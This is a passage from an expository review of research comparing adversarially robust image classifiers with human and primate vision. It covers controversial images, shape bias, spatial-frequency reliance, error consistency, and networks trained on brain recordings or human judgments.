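Images that made two standard CIFAR-10 networks disagree didn't appear to contain any of the ten categories. When one of the two models was robust, people tended to agree with it. But as Reznik and colleagues point out, images that made two robust models disagree were often unrecognisable.

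Overall, a hybrid network trained both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to model their distribution predicted people's ratings best, with the two robust networks just behind. On the controversial images alone, the robust networks and the hybrid did not differ significantly. On ordinary photographs, a standard network first trained on ImageNet predicted the ratings best. For handwritten digits, a robust network trained with an ℓ2 budget came fourth, and one trained with an ℓ∞ budget did significantly worse. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

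These results favour robust networks over standard ones. They are less informative about how closely robust networks match people, because many of the images showed nothing that people could name. A classifier learns to tell dogs from cats, not dogs from meaningless patterns, so a confident answer to a meaningless pattern is little evidence of how it distinguishes dogs from cats.

### Robust ImageNet models against people

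Reznik and colleagues therefore made controversial images that contain object-like forms. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255: two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. Under a strong attack at that budget, the four label between 42.2% and 62.3% of images correctly. The images came from BigGAN, the generator that earlier served as a yardstick for robust classifiers' pictures:

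1. Pick two classifiers and give each a different target class from a list of eight, which includes golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship.
2. Describe a candidate image by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 are BigGAN's usual random input, and the other two set how BigGAN mixes the two target classes.
3. Generate 22 candidates, and score each by how much probability the two classifiers give to their respective targets.
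4. Shift the search towards the better candidates and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search from eight random starting points, and keep the three most controversial images.

The quantity the search minimises is

$$L=-\log p_A(a\mid x)-\log p_B(b\mid x)$$

where a and b are the target classes of classifiers A and B. The search never computes a gradient, so a classifier gains nothing from having uninformative gradients. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

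Sixty online participants each judged 168 of the images without a time limit. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received judgments from ten people.

| Who predicted a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images targeting them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
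| The four classifiers, on images targeting the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant, on all images | 81.3% on average |

The failures also occurred on unambiguous pictures. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the targeted classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority of other participants matched at least 92.6%.

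A second measure also included how strongly each classifier preferred its answer and how confident each person was. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correspondence. ResNet-101 scored 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L 0.148, both significantly above zero, while neither transformer's score was. The convolutional networks' preferences were evidently a little weaker when people disagreed with their answers.

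### Did the selection of images force the result?

One objection is that Reznik and colleagues kept images because two classifiers disagreed about them, so at least one classifier had to be wrong every time. The objection is partly valid, because a person choosing between the two classifiers' answers must agree with exactly one. The four agreement rates therefore had to average about 50%, however humanlike the classifiers were.

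The selection did not determine how agreement would be divided among the four classifiers. To show this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose category preferences came from one of the classifiers and who disagreed among themselves as much as real people do. That classifier matched the simulated participants' answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images targeting it. A classifier that captured people's category judgments would therefore have stood out, but none of the four did. In each of the six pairings, each classifier matched between 42.1% and 57.9% of people's answers, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

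The near-chance figures therefore rule out each of the four as a good model of human categorisation, but they don't measure how far the group as a whole is from people. Suppose all four matched people on nearly every possible image and made rare, unrelated mistakes. A search for disagreements would find those mistakes, and each classifier would still score about 50%.

The 17 further models give a better estimate of the gap between models and people, because nobody made or selected images to fool them. If we count guessing as 0 and perfect agreement as 100, their average of 67.3% becomes 35, and the 81.3% for another participant becomes 63. The models probably agree with people more often on everyday photographs, because each image here fools at least one robust network and the further models may share some of that network's weaknesses, but the same images confused people much less than the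 models.

Each of the four classifiers also did much better on images targeting the other three than on images targeting itself. Much of each classifier's disagreement with people must therefore be specific to that classifier, which fits the evidence from model metamers that networks have idiosyncratic invariances.

Across the 17 further models, neither measure of agreement with people correlated significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or model size. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four original classifiers, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust, on images targeting other models. However, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only 17 models, and all of them were already quite robust, with 42.3% to 64.4% accuracy under a 100-step attack.

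Reznik and colleagues scored no standard models, so we can't tell from their experiment whether adversarial training moves category boundaries closer to people's. The experiments with CIFAR-10 suggest that standard networks would have done worse. All 21 models were also trained for the same ℓ∞ budget. Networks trained with an ℓ2 budget were better at steering people's answers in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, and the ℓ2 network did better than the ℓ∞ network on handwritten digits, so it would be worth repeating the test with ℓ2 models.

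### Why robustness leaves category boundaries open

Adversarial training covers only a small neighbourhood around each training photograph. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, that neighbourhood extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, whereas two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. If we gradually blend a photograph of a dog into one of a lion, the training objective covers less than 5% of the path at each end. The network has to change its answer somewhere in between, and two networks with the same robust accuracy can switch at quite different points.

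The architecture and the training photographs also shape the rest of the boundary's path, and images made by following robust models' gradients show that adversarial training has effects well beyond the neighbourhoods it covers. This may be why the untargeted models agreed with people more often than chance. But nothing in the objective moves the boundary towards where people put it.

A larger budget would cover more of the path, but it creates the opposite problem, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that leads people to give it a different label:

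$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people label } x+\delta \text{ differently from } x\}$$

If the training budget is below ε*, the size of change at which people start to see something else, larger changes that people ignore may still fool the network. If the budget is above ε*, training pushes the network to keep the old label for an image that people now see differently. Pixel norms match human perception poorly, so no single budget avoids both errors.

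Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the second error on handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel value. When the researchers edited digits by hand within this limit, people changed their label for 88% of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. When an automated method made the edits, people changed their label for 37% of the digits, and the classifier agreed with people 60% of the time. More robust classifiers disagreed with people more often on such images.

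Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the pixel norm with a distance that matches human judgment is as hard as classifying images exactly as people do. Under such a distance, each image would be closer to every image people put in the same category than to any image they put in another, so anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

On ImageNet, current budgets are too small for the second error to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, more than six times the common budget of 3. The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found therefore probably come mostly from regions that adversarial training doesn't cover. Reznik and colleagues suggest that training a network to model the distribution of images might help there, because that objective also applies away from the photographs. The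 hybrid CIFAR-10 network's success supports this idea, but nobody has tested it with controversial images from ImageNet classes.

### The scale of detail used for recognition

People and robust networks also differ in which details they use to recognise an object. Spatial frequency describes the scale of detail in an image, as the number of light-dark cycles that would fit across it. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter for recognition in 14 people and 76 networks:

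1. Turn ImageNet photographs grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise confined to a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The seven bands were centred between 1.75 and 112 cycles per image.
3. Ask the person or network to choose among 16 categories.
4. For each band, find how strong the noise must be to bring accuracy down to 50%. If weak noise is enough, recognition depends heavily on that band.
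5. Fit a bell curve to these sensitivities, and take its width at half its height as the width of the recognition channel.

People's channel was one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments found about the same width for recognising letters and stripes. The networks' channels were 2.3 to almost 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that people can ignore made the networks perform worse.

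Subramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ℓ2 adversarial training budget, from 0 to 5, and found that more robust networks generally had even wider channels. Of all 76 networks, the one trained at a budget of 1 had the widest channel, so the growth can't have continued up to 5. In V1 comparisons, by contrast, robust networks' preferences for stripe width moved closer to those of macaque cells. The two results are compatible because the V1 comparisons concern single units in an early layer, while the channel measurements concern the network's final decision.

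The widening may be partly an artefact. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) point out in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. Suppose a standard network gets 90% of the grey images right and a robust one 55%. Noise that lowers both accuracies by 10 points would push only the robust network below the 50% threshold, making its channel look wider. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divide each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the noise-free images. Poor recognition at low contrast is also a difference from people, but the test is meant to measure the effect of noise.

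Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary images and images with everything outside the human channel scrambled. The networks relied more on the human channel but became less robust, and the effect grew with the share of scrambled images. Their representations were also no closer to human brain scans than an ordinary network's. Preserving only coarse detail instead made networks slightly more robust.

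But in networks that earlier researchers had trained to match brain scans, reliance on the human channel correlated almost perfectly with robustness (ρ = 0.98). Shao and colleagues conclude that using the human channel is probably a by-product of learning humanlike representations. A network trained on scrambled images learns where to find information but not which information to extract.

### Shape, texture and distorted images

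Another test compares how much networks and people rely on an object's shape rather than its texture. It uses cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 96% for people, while most networks trained on ImageNet usually choose the texture.

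Adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that shape bias rose with every increase in the perturbation budget used in training, and at the largest budget it exceeded that of nearly all the other models they tested. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift with ℓ∞ budgets, with smaller and wider convolutional networks, and with transformers.

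| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust, ℓ2 = 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (share labelled by shape) | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Low contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 66.1% |
| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
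| Rotated | 73.9% | 63.8% | 64.1% | 84.5% |

Robust ResNet-50s improved clearly on silhouettes, hardly at all on edge drawings, and not on sketches. All three kinds of image remove most of the texture, so if adversarial training had simply made the networks better at using shape, they should have improved on all of them. A good part of the shift on cue-conflict images therefore probably comes from weaker use of texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the related point that cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network may represent shape well and still classify these images by texture.

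The images may also unfairly favour texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does, and that it also carries colour and bits of local outline. This objection weakens the contrast between people and standard networks more than the contrast between standard and robust networks, which saw identical images.

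Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the shift to frequency. Fine texture consists largely of high frequencies, which adversarial perturbations also exploit, so a network that learns to resist the perturbations must rely more on the low frequencies that carry overall shape. They say adversarial training also seems to hurt most on distortions that change an image's mix of frequencies, such as lowered contrast. They acknowledge that frequency doesn't explain everything. On images repainted in the style of artworks, for example, robust convolutional networks did better than standard ones, but the robust transformer did worse.

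Adversarially robust networks lose a lot of accuracy on distorted images. At low contrast, the standard ResNet-50 outperformed people, while the robust versions got less than half as many images right as people did. The robust versions were also about 12 points less accurate on clean images, but that can't account for a drop of more than 50 points. Geirhos and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks performed worse on random distortions the more robust they were, and that turning images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. People have no such trouble recognizing a dog in a faded photograph, so by this measure adversarial training makes networks less humanlike.

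Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that networks with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Do robust models make the same mistakes as people?

To compare mistakes, vision researchers use Cohen's kappa, which they call error consistency. If two observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, then

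$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},\qquad e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here e is the agreement expected by chance. For two observers who are each right 90% of the time, e is 0.82, so if they agree on 91% of images, their error consistency is 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 judgments from 90 people in a laboratory, using 17 kinds of altered image and showing each picture for a fifth of a second. They tested 52 models on the same images, including ResNet-50 networks trained at several ℓ2 budgets.

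| Training budget (ℓ2) | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Robust networks made somewhat more humanlike errors, even though the most robust ones made more errors overall. Most of the gain came by a perturbation budget of 1. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 added almost nothing and lowered accuracy by three points. Gavrikov and colleagues found similar gains in other architectures. Error consistency rose from 0.186 to about 0.23 for the smaller ResNet-18, and from 0.195 to 0.241 for a small transformer.

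The gain in error consistency (kappa) doesn't seem to come from a smaller gap between the networks' accuracy and people's, though a smaller gap alone can raise kappa. The average squared gap was 0.086 for the standard network and 0.087 for the most robust one, yet the most robust network had much higher error consistency.

The size of the gain is less certain. Compared with another standard ResNet-50 in the same benchmark, which scored 0.208, training at a budget of 3 adds only about half as much. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the benchmark with confidence intervals and found that the intervals overlap, so the data don't settle how the models differ. The effect is probably real, because scores rise steadily with the budget in several architectures, but these comparisons aren't independent confirmations because they reuse the same images and people.

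After the recalculation, people's errors still resembled one another's more than any model's errors resembled people's. In the original benchmark, the model closest to people was CLIP, with a score of 0.281. It was trained on 400 million images without adversarial perturbations.

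## Training models to be more humanlike and measuring their robustness

Adversarial training makes networks more humanlike on some measures. If robustness and humanlike vision share a cause, training a network to resemble people or brains should also make it harder to fool, even if it never sees an adversarial example in training. Researchers have tried this with gradients, neural recordings, brain scans, similarity judgments and maps of the image regions that people find important.

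A gain in robustness is weak evidence on its own that the brain data helped, because many extra training objectives make a network slightly more robust. One check is to pair the brain responses with the wrong images during training, which keeps the overall statistics of the data but destroys the information about each image. The attacks also have to be strong, because some networks resist weaker ones only by masking the gradients that an attacker uses to decide how to change the image. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, guards against this partly by including one that uses no gradients.

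### Training for recognisable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. They minimised

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_k,\;g(x,k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, f(x)ₖ is the network's raw score for class k, and g(x, k) is a target gradient, a picture of how x should change to look more like class k. The cosine is 1 when the score's gradient with respect to x points in the same direction as the target. This term constrains the gradient's direction but not its length. The network trains only on unaltered photographs.

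Ganz and colleagues computed the targets without using a robust network, because the new network might otherwise inherit its robustness. They tried two methods. The simpler one subtracts the photograph x from a representative of class k, such as an arbitrary training photograph or the average of the whole class. The other uses a diffusion model to estimate the ideal classifier's gradient, which is the difference between two scores.

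They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 = 0.5 | Under attack, ℓ∞ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
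| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The network trained with the diffusion targets gained most of the ℓ2 robustness that adversarial training provides, but lost more clean accuracy. It was much less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained specifically against them. Increasing λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust.

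Adversarial training did much worse than the diffusion targets in two other settings. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Even the class average gave 58.90%. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.02% for the diffusion targets and about 43% for adversarial training. Adversarial training is known to perform poorly in both settings, so these results are stronger evidence of its weaknesses than of a general advantage for aligned gradients.

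Static turns a gradient away from its useful direction and also makes it longer, which makes the model easier to attack. Suppose the useful part of a gradient has length 1 and the static, perpendicular to it, has length 3. The whole gradient then has length √10, or about 3.2, so a small attack can change the score by up to about 3.2 times the attack's size. If training removes the static and leaves the useful part unchanged, an attack of the same size can change the score by less than a third as much.

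The results fit this account, which doesn't require the targets to reflect human vision in any detail. Pointing every "dog" gradient at one arbitrary dog photograph was enough for 46.63% accuracy under attack. The method also worked on a toy task without perception, in which all the data lie along a straight line in a plane. Aligning the gradients raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%, evidently because it made the network less sensitive to steps off the line. I think the experiment is good evidence for the geometric explanation of robust gradients, but much weaker evidence that seeing as people do makes a network robust.

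When Ganz and colleagues added their loss to adversarial training, accuracy against the attack used in training rose by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. This is also what one would expect if the two methods had mostly the same effect.

In *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla guide training with a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, and add a term that rewards stability under noise. Their ResNet-18 scored 57% and 23% on the same two AutoAttack tests, almost the same as with the diffusion targets. Under a weaker ℓ∞ attack, 10 steps of projected gradient descent, it scored 35% instead of 23%. Their preliminary ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the baseline kept 43% accuracy under attack at 4/255, where a standard network would normally score close to zero.

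### Mouse recordings

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice, about 8,000 neurons at a time, as the animals viewed thousands of greyscale photographs. Single responses were very noisy, so the researchers first trained a small network to predict them and used its predictions instead. From these they calculated how similar the mouse responses to any two photographs were, and trained a ResNet-18 to reproduce the similarities while it learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images:

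$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\big[\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{network}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\big]^2$$

Here S is the similarity between the responses to images i and j, ranging from −1 to 1, and α sets the weight of the mouse data. Under the strongest random noise, the network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for a standard network.

The gain against adversarial perturbations was far smaller. For each of 1,000 images, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make each network misclassify it, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

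| Similarities used in training | Median change needed, ℓ∞ | Median change needed, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Features of another network (VGG19) | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Shuffled data produced about half of the gain on both norms, so only the other half can come from how the mouse brain represents particular images. Fooling the mouse-trained network took an ℓ∞ change of 0.0034, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image file. Fooling an adversarially trained network took a change of 0.029, more than eight times as large.

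The small gain is probably real. Li and colleagues tried many settings for each attack and later added six more attacks. Those that alter as few pixels as possible worked equally well on all the networks, which the team takes as evidence that the gradients were not masked.

### A front end modelled on V1

Another approach is to build known properties of V1 into the network instead of training it on recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues did this in 2020 after finding that adversarially trained networks resemble V1 more closely than standard ones. Their VOneNets replace a network's first layers with fixed filters that detect stripes of various widths and angles. The filters are matched to measurements from macaques, and noise added to their output imitates the variability of real neurons. The networks resisted small perturbations without adversarial training.

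Su and Kempe (2023) retested the idea in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, using a small network on CIFAR-10 and a standard ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. They argue that the original comparison with adversarial training was more favourable because it used attacks at a sixteenth of the standard strength.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
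|---|---|---|---|
| V1-like filters with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1-like filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Robustness should be judged by the most successful attack. For the V1-like network, that was simple projected gradient descent, which reduced its accuracy to 9.5%. AutoAttack alone would make this network look slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, as in the last row. It probably did worse on the noisy networks because their responses change from one run to the next, which disrupts its search.

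The wavelets in the table are a standard mathematical way of breaking an image into patterns of different sizes and orientations, and they aren't fitted to monkey data. They did better than the V1-like filters, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on the details of macaque V1. Wavelets do resemble V1 filters in a general way, though, and that broader similarity could still help. Without noise, neither kind of filter provided any real protection.

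Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how the noise helps. They slightly perturbed one photograph in many ways and tracked the resulting cloud of responses through each network. The cloud stayed compact from layer to layer in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but grew in a VOneNet, much as it did in a standard network. Because of the VOneNet's noise, however, the unaltered photograph also produces a cloud of responses, and the two clouds overlap when the perturbations are small. Small perturbations therefore can't easily push the network outside the range of responses it already handles. Larger perturbations produce responses outside the overlap, which fits the poor results at standard attack strength.

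Adversarially trained networks and VOneNets are both more robust than standard networks and more like V1, but they resist perturbations in different ways, which makes a single shared cause less likely. VOneAlexNet's metamers were also harder for people to recognise than those of an equally robust network that blurs its internal signals.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) extend the front end with a model of the processing that comes before V1, aiming to handle common image corruptions.

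### Macaque recordings

V1 responds to local edges and stripes, so training on recordings from later visual areas might work better. In 2022 Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained the late stages of a network to match recordings from macaque IT. According to *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the network then matched IT better on new animals and new images, agreed better with human behaviour on several benchmarks, and became more robust to adversarial attacks. Of the experiments with neural recordings, this one best fits the idea that robustness and humanlike vision have a shared cause, because one change to the training improved all three measures.

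Jain and colleagues aligned three stages of a small network with macaque V1, V4 and IT while training it on CIFAR-100. They tested it on 19 ordinary corruptions, such as fog, blur and compression, but not on adversarial perturbations. The results depended heavily on how they measured the match between network and brain. When they used VICReg, alignment with all three areas significantly improved accuracy on four corruptions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. When they used deep canonical correlation analysis, which earlier work had favoured, alignment did not significantly improve accuracy on any corruption.

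Their shuffled control is not a sufficient baseline on its own. Under deep canonical correlation analysis, networks trained on correctly matched recordings did far better than those trained on shuffled ones, but no better than networks trained without any recordings, so the shuffled data must have made performance worse. The VICReg results are more convincing evidence that the recordings helped, because networks trained on correctly matched data beat both baselines on contrast, fog and frost. However, the network was weak, with only about 45% accuracy on clean images, and the recordings covered just 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

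The network also improved on contrast, whereas adversarial training makes networks much worse on low-contrast images. The effect of the macaque data therefore wasn't simply a milder version of the effect of adversarial training.

### Guidance from human brain scans

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network to match later visual areas of the human brain makes it more robust than training it to match earlier ones. They used fMRI responses, mainly from one person, to nearly 10,000 photographs. For each of seven visual regions, they trained one network to predict the region's response to any image. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify images into 50 ImageNet categories and to reproduce the predicted responses, using the same late layer for both tasks.

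All seven guided networks were more robust than the controls, and robustness generally increased from the earliest regions to the latest. V1 and V2 gave the least, V4 more, and TO (temporal-occipital) the most. Random targets and responses to the wrong images gave no comparable benefit. The order stayed the same under AutoAttack, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain it. The order also held when the researchers froze the networks' features and used them to write captions, which suggests that the robustness lies in the features, not just the final classification step.

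The ranking of the regions is weaker evidence about the brain. TO, which had the largest effect, also had the cleanest fMRI signal, and it is better known for responding to motion than for recognising objects. The researchers also used every region to guide the same late layer, which may suit late regions better than V1. They compared guidance with weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, rather than with adversarial training, so how guided networks would compare with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 remains open. Guided networks relied more on shape than the weight-decay networks, and at similar levels of smoothness they better resisted attacks designed on a standard network.

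In their 2026 follow-up, Shao and colleagues tested whether these networks are robust because they rely on different spatial frequencies. The more robust guided networks relied more on the human channel, more on the coarsest detail (ρ = 0.87) and less on the finest (ρ = −0.81). But training networks directly to use the human channel had made them less robust, and adding the coarsest detail to that training didn't reverse the harm. Favouring coarse detail alone improved robustness a little, but less than brain guidance had, even though it shifted the networks' reliance on frequencies much further. Frequency can therefore account for only part of the effect of brain guidance.

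An earlier experiment found that a fixed filter that removes fine detail from the image before it enters the network helped. Shao and colleagues point out that such a filter also changes the gradients an attacker follows, which makes it hard to tell real robustness from masking. They suspect that brain guidance works by changing how the network arranges categories, making each more compact and easier to separate from the others. That would fit the frequency results, but they haven't yet shown which changes in arrangement produce the robustness.

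### Human similarity judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on human behaviour instead of brain activity. Their data were 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the features of a large vision model to reproduce these choices and people's uncertainty about them, then used the adjusted model to label 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned a range of other vision models on those labels.

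The fine-tuned models agreed with people much more often, especially about broad categories. On triplets of very different things, where a model has to judge, for example, that a lizard belongs with a fish and not a plant, the original models matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 66–69%, above the 62% agreement among people.

The paper also reports better robustness to shifts between training and test images, as opposed to small perturbations. One test, BREEDS, trains a model on some subtypes of a category and tests it on others, as if it had to recognise dogs from breeds it hadn't seen. The other, ImageNet-A, uses unaltered natural photographs. The "A" stands for adversarial, because its creators selected photographs that models tend to get wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every model, by up to 9.5 points, and the gains were comparable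 to those from methods designed for such shifts.

Neither test involves a worst-case perturbation, so the gains can't be compared with those from adversarial training. A model could learn that lizards belong with fish and still change its answer when a faint pattern is added to a picture of a lizard. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training brings CLIP's similarity judgments closer to people's. Running AutoAttack on the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues have released would show whether making a model's similarity judgments more humanlike also makes it more adversarially robust.

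## Whether robustness, accuracy or scale tracks humanlike vision

Experiments that train networks on brain data or human judgments can isolate one cause, but each covers only a few networks. Researchers have also compared hundreds of existing networks to see which properties correlate with humanlike vision.

If humanlikeness depends on accuracy, networks should become more humanlike as their ImageNet scores rise, and adversarial training should make them less humanlike because it lowers clean accuracy. If it depends on robustness, a robust network should be more humanlike than a standard one of equal accuracy, and the most robust networks should be the most humanlike. If neither matters in general, the result should depend on which measure of humanlikeness researchers choose.

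The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Accuracy correlated positively with similarity to the brain in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, but it correlated negatively (−0.70) with how closely networks' decision variables matched monkeys'.

### Larger perturbations in less relevant places

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, measured two properties of 283 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs from different categories. Perturbation tolerance is the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change they could find that altered a network's answer. Adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between that change and a map of the parts of the photograph that people find important, so it is high when the change falls mostly on those parts.

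The maps come from ClickMe, an online project in which people used a mouse to mark the parts of an image that help identify the object. The marks tend to cover animals' faces, the wheels and fronts of cars, and the wings and cockpits of aeroplanes. They show what people consider informative, which may not be exactly what their visual systems use.

The location of a perturbation matters because people can ignore even a large change if it misses the parts of the image they use to recognise the object. An attack that has to distort a monkey's face to fool a network would probably make the monkey harder for people to recognise too, but noise scattered over the leaves behind it would not.

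More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations (ρ = 0.70), but the perturbations that fooled them fell less on the features people use (ρ = −0.53). The most accurate network, a giant transformer named EVA, labelled 89.57% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had an adversarial alignment of −0.15, meaning that attacks on it tended to fall outside the features people use. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

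Some of this trade-off may come from architecture. Transformers were more tolerant than convolutional networks on average, but less well aligned. Because transformers replaced convolutional networks at the top of the ImageNet rankings, both trends would have appeared even if accuracy itself had no effect on tolerance or alignment.

The tolerance result also depends on a weak attack. Because they had 283 networks to test, Linsley and colleagues used only three steps of projected gradient descent for each perturbation size. Such a short search can easily miss a smaller perturbation that would also fool the network, especially if the network's gradients change direction quickly. They found a similar pattern with a much stronger attack, but only in a very small test. Their most surprising finding, that EVA was about as tolerant as adversarially trained ResNet-50s, therefore needs confirmation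 with a stronger attack.

### Training networks to use the features people use

The same experiment included 14 "harmonized" networks, which Linsley and colleagues had trained to rely on the features marked in the ClickMe maps. The training loss is

$$L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big(z(P_i(g(x)))\big)^{+}-\big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here g(x) is a map of how strongly each part of image x affects the network's answer, computed from the network's gradient, and φ is the human map. P shrinks both maps to each of N resolutions, so the network has to match the overall layout as well as the details. The function z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The other two terms are the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights. Nearly 200,000 training images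 had human maps, and the networks learned from the rest with ordinary training.

Harmonization resembles the method Ganz and colleagues used to train for recognisable gradients, and neither uses adversarial examples. Harmonization's training target is less specific, because a ClickMe map shows only where the network should be sensitive, not how each pixel should change.

| | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Harmonized ResNet-50 |
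|---|---|---|
| Average perturbation needed (the paper's own scale) | 23.95 | 14.69 |
| ImageNet accuracy | about 63% | 77.17% |
| Where successful attacks fall | Background as much as the object, or more | Mainly features people use |

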